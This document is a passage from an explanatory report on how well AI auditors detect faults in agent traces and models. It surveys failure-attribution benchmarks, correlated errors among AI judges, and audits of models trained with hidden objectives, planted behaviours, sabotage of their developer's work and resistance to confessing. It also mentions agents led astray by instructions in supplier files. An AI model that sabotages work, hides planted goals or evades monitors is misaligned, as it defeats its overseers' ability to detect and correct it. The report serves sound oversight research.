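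An auditor's score can also depend on who plants the faults. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking the records of agents that operate computers. On its builders' own test, the pipeline caught 24 of 26 corrupted records, gave no verdict on the other two and accepted all 10 clean ones. The builders then had a Gemini agent design new cases from the rules, the data format and sample records, and ran the cases once without reading them. The pipeline caught 25 of 39 corruptions, passed 12 as clean and rejected 3 of 16 clean records. The builders dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected answers, so the true figures may be better. Accepting 10 out of 10 clean records in the first test was compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%, so the rejections in the second should not have been a surprise.

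A test with few real faults gives little evidence about how often an auditor misses them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had auditors from three model families check 40 agent runs for cheating, and all 120 verdicts were clean. If the runs really were clean, this suggests that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't measure misses, and all three auditors could miss the same cheating. The auditors also reliably detected known cheating in five earlier runs, but even a perfect score on five faults leaves an upper bound of 45% on the miss rate.

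### Auditing a whole model for planted behaviours

Some AI auditors examine a model rather than the trace of one run. They question the model, and sometimes inspect its internal computations, to find tendencies its developer would not want. Such an audit could show whether the model installed on 10 March tends to obey instructions in supplier files, but not what the model did on 17 March.

Researchers seed the fault in these tests by training a behaviour into the model. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it blind. Three found the objective. Researchers can repeat such a test any number of times with fresh copies of an AI auditor, but not with people who already know the answer.

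Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports tests of three such auditors. The first, an investigator agent, tended to stick to its early hypotheses and solved the game above in only 13% of attempts. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so these figures may be too high for other cases. The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs it distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of probing conversations and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious ones.

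*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

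The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal computations helped less, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because targets confessed to faults they did not have. How the target learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

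The investigators sometimes missed the answer even when the evidence stated it. One model had learned to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries available to the investigator described this directly, but it mistook the behaviour for flattery. A tool's success at surfacing evidence therefore doesn't establish how well an auditor using the tool will perform.

The scoring behind these success rates was also lenient. Every target had a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty, so Sheshadri and colleagues measured no false-alarm rate. If an auditor gave a company ten theories about its purchasing agent, at most one of them right, the company would still have to do most of the work of finding out which, if any, was correct.

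Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include clean models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two clean versions. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. Five models is a small sample, so the miss rate could still be as high as 63% and the false-alarm rate as high as 78% (95% upper bounds).

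Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report on the other two saboteurs omitted these findings, and their average scores were similar to those of the benign models. Treutlein and colleagues note that the benign versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and that the agent would have succeeded alone against a better-behaved baseline. For an auditor that covers a year of invoices, testing its verdicts on single traces would not show whether its final report includes the faults it found.

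### Finding the faulty step in a trace

In failure attribution, which is closer to the work on the twice-paid invoice, the auditor receives the trace of a failed run and has to name the step or agent that caused the failure. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. One part has traces of about 9 steps, and the other has traces of about 29 steps from hand-crafted systems.

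Recent models still often fail to identify the step where the mistake occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the traces to several commercial models and simply asked them to find the mistake. The best step accuracy was 52% on the short traces (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39% on the long ones (Opus 4.8). The percentages imply that the long set had only 28 traces, so the true accuracy there could easily be 20% or 60%. The models named the right agent more often, up to 82% of the time on the long traces, but an agent may act many times in one run, so naming it may not identify the faulty step.

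Specialised methods do somewhat better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to rank steps using the internal activations of an open model that had processed the trace. The table compares the network's step accuracy on four benchmarks with that of random choice and of GPT-5.6 Luna judging the trace one step at a time.

| Benchmark | Failures | Random | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast | ReCast trained on the same benchmark |
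|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short traces | Natural | 16% | 32% | 45% | No |
| Who&When, long traces | Natural | 6% | 19% | 33% | No |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Natural | 13% | 29% | 36% | No |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Natural | 6% | 16% | 27% | No |
| AFTraj | Two-thirds injected | 11% | 54% | 84% | Yes |
| Who&When Pro | Injected | 26% | 64% | 91% | Yes |

The highest scores come from benchmarks made mostly or wholly of injected faults. *Who&When Pro*, from 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs, each built by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. This produces a large set of failures whose labels are known with certainty, which natural failures cannot provide. But ReCast was trained on other runs from those benchmarks, so the table doesn't show whether the high scores come from injection, training or both.

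Auditors often mistake a later step for the original fault. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts look worse than the click, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of them. The paper's method passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they drew on. It reached 47.6% and 34.5% on the two parts of Who&When, using different test splits from Jin and colleagues'. In the invoice case, the payment is the most conspicuous step, but the mistake may have come when the agent first treated a settled invoice as outstanding.

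Incomplete records cause some of the difficulty. Who&When stores what the agents wrote but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from such logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs and settings. Their best method for reading traces identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, step accuracy fell to 17%. Letting the auditor rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

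People can also disagree about the right answer. Jin and colleagues define the faulty step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues choose the point where failure became inevitable, so if a later checker was supposed to catch the error, they attribute the failure to the checker. If a second agent had approved the 17 March payment, the two definitions could point to different agents. Even with one definition, before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of only 0.64 on which step was faulty, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

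Coarser questions are easier to answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes an AI judge that works out why an agent failed a software task, including whether the task itself was defective. The best version, which could run code in an isolated environment, had an agreement score of 0.833 with people, compared with 0.929 between people. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. A weak auditor of the purchasing agent might similarly attribute too many of the agent's failures to the payment system.

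### When a benchmark gives the answer away

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked whether high scores on these benchmarks show that a judge (the model that names the faulty step) has compared that step with the rest of the run. For example, an agent might declare a book ready to be placed although an earlier step records that the book was not there. A judge needs both steps to spot the contradiction. But if the later step's wording gives the fault away, a judge can score well without comparing the steps, and will fail when the wording is different. Xu and Gao propose four tests.

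Input restriction tests whether a simple predictor can find the labelled step from only part of the trace. Xu and Gao tried this on 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent in *Who&When Pro*. Their predictor was a classifier that weighs how often each word occurs. It was trained on other tasks and scored each step separately, and it found the faulty step in all 311 runs. Three language models used without special training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, found it in 56% to 59% of runs. The classifier also found the faulty step in 95% of another agent's 3,276 runs. The ALFAgent runs contained a second clue. The injection process left no reasoning text after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right in 310 of the 311 runs.

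A cue's existence does not show that a judge uses it, so the cue-following test moves the cue and leaves the error in place. Let $f(X)$ be the judge's answer on trace $X$, $c(X)$ the step the cue points to, and $\tau$ the change that moves the cue. The follow rate is

$$\Pr[\,f(\tau(X)) = c(\tau(X)) \mid f(X) = c(X),\ c(\tau(X)) \neq c(X)\,]$$

which is the share of answers that move with the cue, among those that originally matched it. Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the empty steps after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 never followed the cue to its new place, and lost only 4 and 9 percentage points of accuracy.

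Judges that had trained on the benchmark's labels did much worse. They scored 99.7% to 100% before the change, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. After it, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36. Before training, the larger model lost only 4.5 points from the same change, so the extra text alone cannot explain the drop. Yet at most 8.4% of the trained judges' answers moved to the cue's new position. Most of their wrong answers pointed to other positions after the error, so the loss of accuracy has to be reported alongside the follow rate, which alone would have made these judges look sound.

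Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the cases that the simple predictor gets wrong. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a word-count classifier each got 82 of 163 failures right, but only 36 were the same failures. GPT-4.1 got 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed, or 57%, so it was clearly doing something the classifier could not. Residual accuracy leaves out the cases that the predictor gets right and the judge misses, so it needs a second measure to cover them. On one set of 168 video runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 errors that always guessing the final step would miss, but it missed 39 that the guess would find.

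The aggregation test recalculates the ranking with a different mix of faults or a different score. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks for every faulty agent in a conversation, an auditor that flags every agent scored 49.2% on a version of F1, nearly tying with GPT-4.1 at 50.0%. The gap widened when only an exactly correct list counted, with flagging every agent scoring 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scoring 20.7%.

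### Why injected faults may not predict natural ones

AFTraj contains 108 injected and 55 natural failures, so Xu and Gao could compare the same methods on both.

| Method | All 163 | Natural | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on a model's activations | 62% | 31% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61% | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 55% | 48% |
| Word-count classifier, one step at a time | 50% | 20% | 66% |

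The activation-based classifier has the highest overall score, but it is far behind both language models on natural faults. It beats DeepSeek V4 Pro overall only when injected faults make up more than 63% of the test, and they make up 66% of AFTraj. A company that chose its auditor by overall score would therefore get the wrong one for natural faults.

The likely reason is that injection changes the text. In *Who&When Pro*, an extra instruction makes the agent go wrong at one chosen step, and that step may read differently from an agent's own mistakes. But the mistake may also be plain enough in the step's text for a careful reader to spot, and Xu and Gao's tests cannot separate these explanations. The kind of task also complicates the comparison, because all of AFTraj's coding failures are injected, while most of its tool-use failures are natural. Among the tool-use failures alone, the activation-based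 classifier's gap between injected and natural faults shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. In a further experiment on 468 tool-use failures, the words of a step helped to locate injected errors but not natural ones, which supports the explanation that injection changes the text.

This casts some doubt on ReCast's 91%, though Xu and Gao did not test ReCast. The same problem affects behaviours planted in whole models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that arises on its own.

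For the purchasing agent, the company could reduce the problem by having the same writer add harmless notes to the clean traces, so that the auditor can't identify the seeded faults by style alone. It should also keep a separate set of natural errors, taken from payments that suppliers or the bank later disputed. With ten such errors a year, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 26% even if the auditor caught them all. The company needs both sets because the seeded faults may be unrealistic and there are few natural ones.

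### What a test report should contain

A buyer or regulator needs enough detail to judge whether the test resembles the work the auditor will do. Xu and Gao recommend that benchmark developers publish the applicable tests beside the main score. For an auditor in use, the report should give:

1. **The auditor as tested.** This includes the model version, instructions, tools, the records it could see, and any training on similar faults.
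2. **The faults.** The report should state how many there were of each kind, who planted them and how, and whether the auditor's builders had seen them. Injected and natural faults need separate results.
3. **Misses, false alarms and missing verdicts.** These should appear as counts with 95% bounds, and related cases should not count as independent ones.
4. **The expected share of false flags.** The calculation should use the fault rate in the auditor's actual work, which is usually far below the rate in the test.
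5. **Simple baselines.** Flagging everything, choosing a step at random, scoring each step alone, and withholding the trace are all cheap to run.
6. **The source of the correct answers.** If people supplied them, the report should say how often they agreed, and it should list any answers disputed after scoring.
7. **The human share of the work.** A result that depended on a researcher reading transcripts for two hours does not describe an auditor running alone.

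The results apply only to the configuration in the first item. An auditor that runs on a provider's model can change overnight, as the purchasing agent did on 10 March, and the company would then have to run the test again.

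## Measuring whether two AI systems make the same mistakes

Testing an auditor on its own measures how often it misses faults, but not how many of a particular agent's mistakes it would catch. An auditor that catches 95% of faults in general will still miss the twice-paid invoice if the supplier's note misleads both it and the agent. False agreement occurs when two systems accept the same false claim. It raises no alarm because the verdicts match, as they would if both systems were right.

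### The false-agreement rate

Consider only claims that are false. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of them that the first and second system wrongly accept, and let $FA$ be the share that both accept. If the errors were independent, $FA$ would be $p_1p_2$. The error correlation $r$ measures how far the overlap exceeds that:

$$r = \frac{FA - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two errors. Each square root is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 when the system errs and 0 when it does not. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same relation in the form

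$$FA = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. False agreement cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates, because it occurs only when the more accurate system is also wrong. The table shows the results for error rates of 10% and 5%.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of the more accurate system's errors that the other exposes |
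|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the middle two correlations, which are averages, one for pairs of models from different families and one for pairs from the same family. The maximum is 0.69 because a correlation of 1 would require the two systems to have equal error rates. Each system's error rate is the same throughout, but depending on the correlation, the second system may expose nearly all of the first one's mistakes or none of them.

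### Programs written independently

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. This approach assumes that programs written independently also fail independently, and in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption. Students at two US universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. On average, a version failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

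The students did not need to copy from each other for this to happen. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The chance that two independently written programs both fail on a random input is then

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

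If 19% of programs fail on each of the harder half of inputs and 1% fail on each of the easier half, the average failure rate is 10%, but two programs fail together on 1.81% of inputs, not the 1% given by multiplying their average failure rates. Multiplying the rates works only when every input is equally hard. There are more reasons for language models to fail together than there were for the students' programs, since different vendors train on much of the same public text.

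### How many auditors a panel is worth

A company might respond by adding more auditors and taking a vote. Suppose each of $n$ auditors makes errors with variance $v$, and every pair has error correlation $r$. The average of their verdicts has variance $v\,(1+(n-1)r)/n$, while the average of $m$ independent auditors would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of auditors:

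$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As the number of auditors $n$ grows, the equivalent number of independent auditors $m$ rises toward a limit of $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between auditors. At a correlation of 0.36, two auditors are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, five to 2.0, and a hundred to 2.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlated among nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Over 1,000 items, the mean error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. On a separate task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the correlation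 was 0.440.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual accuracy but made errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. On two similar sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although nobody could have picked that judge without knowing the correct answers. Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9%), whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

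Some of this could arise because the correct answers are themselves doubtful, since people often disagree about such sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed and found that shared difficulty explained 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. The true share may be larger, because the items people disagree about are not necessarily the ones models find hard. Having the judges reason in writing before they answered raised the correlation to 0.456.

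The effective number measures the noise in an average, not how often every auditor accepts the same false claim. For a single agent and a single auditor, the false-agreement rate is more useful.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, whose questions had more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

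A Google model and a model from the company Writer, one of the closest pairs, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A buyer who chose one to audit the other because they came from different vendors would have gained almost no independence.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This measure takes the agreement between two models' answers, including their probabilities, and subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show.

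Both studies used older models, but the pattern also appears in recent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When a decision model called Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to one of these language models, which cost far more to run, therefore added at most 2.7 percentage points to the accuracy of the best single judge, even with the cut-offs chosen in hindsight.

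That study counts departures from human ratings as errors, and on most of the graded scales Jev and the language models were all stricter than the people. The human raters may have followed a convention that was not in the instructions. An auditor with the same instructions as the agent could make the same mistake, for instance if neither knew that the company always telephones a supplier before changing its bank details.

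### Whether a second model family helps

The usual advice is to choose an auditor from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by putting the same claims to 15 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) from five families. Besides the models' own yes-or-no answers, they used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Two ways of training the probes gave these averages:

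| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation fell with both methods, but false agreement fell by less than a percentage point with one and rose slightly with the other. The rise came from two families that supplied only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed-family pairs, and they were less accurate than the rest. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether two models share a family does little to predict how often they will falsely agree.

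The formula shows why the lower correlation helped so little. These probes wrongly accepted about a fifth of false claims. At that rate, about half of all false agreement happens by chance, and lowering the correlation doesn't reduce that half. With more accurate systems, chance agreement shrinks faster than correlated agreement, so correlation matters more. The next table gives the false-agreement rate for an agent and an auditor that start with equal error rates.

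| Error rate of each | Correlation 0.36 | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.36, auditor's error rate halved | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.49% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.26% | 0.06% |

Cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes 16% of false agreement in the first row and 27% in the last. Halving the auditor's error rate removes more in every row if the correlation stays the same, but it may rise, because more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. For an agent with a 5% error rate, switching from an auditor with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.26 to one with a 5% error rate reduces false agreement unless the new correlation exceeds 0.41. A company choosing between two auditors of similar accuracy should therefore take the less correlated one, but a large difference in accuracy will usually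 matter more than a change of model family.

Gorbett and colleagues compared the mass-mean probes with the models' own answers, adjusted so that both output "true" equally often. False agreement was 9.1% for the probes and 13.3% for the answers. The probes' errors were no less correlated (0.28 against 0.25), so their lower false agreement came entirely from making fewer errors.

The last column shows the benefit of real independence, but changing vendors does not come close to achieving it. Among the 36 pairs in Kohli's panel, the lowest correlation was 0.16. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model assumes that correlation varies much more with substrate. When both systems miss 10% of faults, its values for the lowest and highest substrate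 grades are equivalent to correlations of 0.89 and about 0.05. The 0.89 figure may be right for two copies of one model, but different models from the same family had average correlations between 0.36 and 0.44 in these two studies.

#### Studies in which a second family helped

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from different families to check whether product descriptions supported a stated colour, material or other attribute. Each model used three different prompts. Three models from different families, with one prompt each, were together right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. All 21 model-prompt pairs together were more accurate than any single pair, although their mean error correlation was 0.36, close to Kohli's figure, and they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

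This conflicts less with Gorbett and colleagues' finding than it seems to. Scarinci and colleagues compared several models with one model asked three times, whereas Gorbett and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of different models from one family. Using a second model may help even if it hardly matters whether that model comes from another family. The accuracy figures also overstate the panel's accuracy, because experts reviewed the 1,416 products on which the panel disagreed with the original label but only a sample of 400 from the rest, and all other cases of agreement counted as correct. Expert review overturned 3% of the panel's verdicts in that sample.

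*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker support from a search for solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by an invalid shortcut. A single Gemini model agreed with human experts on 71.6% of solutions, and a panel of models from three families agreed on 75.4%. The panel also had improved instructions, so the gain may not come from the extra families. In both cases, no model could judge its own solutions. Removing this restriction raised the panel's agreement to 77.7%.

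In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), an auditor model reads another model's reasoning and answer, then gives the final answer. The test questions contained misleading cues, such as a false statement that experts recommended a particular option. With that cue, Qwen2.5-72B was right 66.5% of the time alone and 82.8% with GPT-4o as its auditor. When Qwen2.5-72B audited a smaller Qwen model, the result was 74.0%, but this is not directly comparable with the GPT-4o result because the audited model was weaker.

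When the cue was the user's own opinion, an audit by GPT-4o did not help (64.0%, against 65.5% without an audit), while an audit by GLM-5, from another vendor, raised the score to 89.0%. GLM-5 scored 88.5% on those questions by itself, so the audit did about as well as asking GLM-5 directly. This suggests that the gain came from the auditor's accuracy on that kind of question.

#### Different evidence instead of a different model

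An auditor can also differ from the agent in what information it uses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. They built one of the reviewers themselves and required it to fetch and read the papers that each manuscript cited. In astrophysics, it found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other reviewer found more than 26.7%. A coding agent with access to the same papers never fetched any. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature already, requiring the reviewer to read the cited papers gave it no advantage.

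Zubeldia and colleagues did not measure error correlation, and their reviewer also combined models from three vendors. Still, the difference between the two fields suggests that fresh evidence helps most where the models lack knowledge of their own. Language models have no prior knowledge of whether a particular company has paid a particular invoice, so requiring the auditor to fetch the bank's record may help the purchasing company more than switching to a model from another vendor.

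### A check that needs no correct answers

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that does not. An auditor presents each system with a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "this invoice has been paid" and "this invoice has not been paid". Exactly one is true, so if both systems accept both statements, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs of statements on which this happens is a lower limit on false agreement, which the paper calls the consistency floor.

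Suppose two systems judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one system accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which is called a flip. A flip is as consistent as a correct answer, so consistency alone can't distinguish the two.

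When both systems flip, their verdicts cannot reveal the shared mistake, because the same verdicts would both be correct if the other statement were the true one. For the same reason, no statistic computed from the verdicts can raise the floor without an assumption about which claims are true.

How much the check catches depends on the kind of error a system makes. From the models' raw answers, it caught 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, but mainly because the models answered "yes" too often. After correction for this bias, it caught 30% to 78%. For probes, it caught 5% to 77%. A high floor proves there is a problem, but a well-trained system rarely contradicts itself, so its floor can be close to zero even when its false-agreement rate is high.

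The two statements must also contradict each other, so that exactly one is true. "The invoice is overdue" and "the invoice is not yet due" are both false if the company has already paid, so the guarantee does not hold for that pair.

In the case of the twice-paid invoice, the most worrying shared error would be a flip, where the note led both the agent and the auditor to conclude that the invoice was outstanding. Both would then accept "not paid" and reject "paid", so the check would find nothing wrong. Only outside evidence, such as the bank's record of the 3 March payment, would show the mistake.

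Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify the individual claims that two probes had wrongly agreed on, so that people could review those first. They trained a detector on both models' activations. Given one false agreement and one correct agreement, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, but only 64% to 66% of the time on datasets it had not trained on. A detector that used one model's activations did just as well, and a plain truth probe did better, at 90% on datasets it had trained on. Shared mistakes thus had no distinct signature, and the best way to find them was to use a more accurate truth probe. Customers of commercial models usually cannot use these methods because they have no access to the activations.

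### Leniency towards the auditor's own family

An auditor might also accept a mistake from a related model that it would reject from another vendor's. Kim and colleagues found what looks like this leniency when they used one model's answers to mark the others. It overrated nearly every model weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without giving the judges the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

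Shared errors could explain both results without any favouritism. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as right whichever model gives it, and models related to the judge share more of its wrong answers. Hiding which model wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it would not reduce the effect of shared errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues looked for favouritism in a setting where shared beliefs should matter little. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, used a description of a planted error to decide whether each AI review had found it. For each of eight reviewers built on a single vendor's model, the researchers took the rate at which the same vendor's judge credited a find and subtracted the average rate of the other two judges. Favouritism would make the difference positive. The difference averaged −1.4 percentage points on astrophysics papers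 (95% interval −2.4 to −0.4) and −0.2 on machine-learning papers (−1.0 to 0.7).

When only one judge credited a find, that judge would come from the reviewer's own family a third of the time if family made no difference, and more often if judges favoured their own family. The actual share was 17% in astrophysics and 24% in machine learning.

This test would not detect a preference shared by all three judges, such as one for a certain style of prose. The task was also unusually clear-cut, and the judges' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.90 or more. When three judges had to decide without an answer key whether a reviewer's complaint was a false alarm, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for leniency there. Although the three studies differ in many ways, together they suggest that an auditor is most likely to pass a related model's mistakes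 when it has only its own knowledge to judge them by. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore have the list of settled invoices, so that it does not have to judge whether the agent's conclusion sounds right.

### When the auditor reads the agent's explanation

If an auditor reads the agent's account first, its errors may no longer be independent of the agent's, even if they otherwise would have been. For instance, the purchasing agent might write that the supplier had asked it to resend an outstanding payment.

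The experiments by Wang and colleagues are relevant here because their auditors saw the audited model's full reasoning. The table shows accuracy on questions that included a claim that most people had chosen a particular option. The audited model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 83.0% alone.

| Auditor | Answering alone | After reading Qwen's reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5% | 72.5% |
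| GLM-5 | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% |

Four of the five auditors did worse after reading another model's work. Kimi-K2.5 went from best when working alone to worst, so anyone who had tested the auditors only on their own would have chosen it. Simple deference cannot explain its fall, because an auditor that copied all of Qwen's answers would have scored about 83%. Wang and colleagues do not establish the cause. They also did not show auditors the answer without the reasoning, or the same answer with a different explanation, so they did not measure the effect of the explanation itself.

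A company could measure how much an agent's explanation affects its own auditor by presenting the same seeded traces three times, once without the explanation, once with it, and once with a false but plausible explanation written for the test. The evidence would be the same each time, so any consistent change in the verdicts over repeated runs would come from the explanation. Removing explanations would be a mistake, because an agent's chain of thought sometimes reveals the fault, for example by mentioning the note. The auditor of the 17 March payment could instead give a first verdict from the tool calls and the bank's record, then read the agent's explanation and give a second. If the two verdicts differ, a person should review what caused the change.

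## Recording a decision so that it can be reconstructed

An auditor can compare the purchasing agent's tool calls with the bank's record only if somebody kept the tool calls. The invoice and the bank's record of a transfer last for years without special effort, but other evidence exists only while the agent is running. The agent's software assembles a prompt, sends it to the model and may then discard it. By the next day, the files used to build the prompt may have changed.

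### What the record should contain

In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise agent developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. The table adds items that an investigator would need to replay a decision (run the same model again on the recorded inputs) or to trace who authorised an action.

| Item | Question it helps to answer | What the investigator loses without it |
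|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including retrieved documents | What reached the system? | Proof that the model received a particular text, and the starting point for a replay |
| Model version, system prompt and other configuration | Which model and configuration ran? | The means to tell an old version's decision from a new one's |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Which model and configuration ran? | A fair replay, since temperature changes how often each choice occurs |
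| Permissions in force at the time | Which model and configuration ran? | The difference between a control that failed and one that never existed |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | What did the system do? | The exact action, and any false information that a tool returned |
| Approvals | What did the system do? | Whether a person accepted the action, and on what information |
| Memory contents | What reached the system? | The influence of earlier sessions |
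| Links between agents | What reached the system? | The origin of an instruction that one agent passed to another |

No row covers what the decision depended on, because an investigator needs most of these items together to test that.

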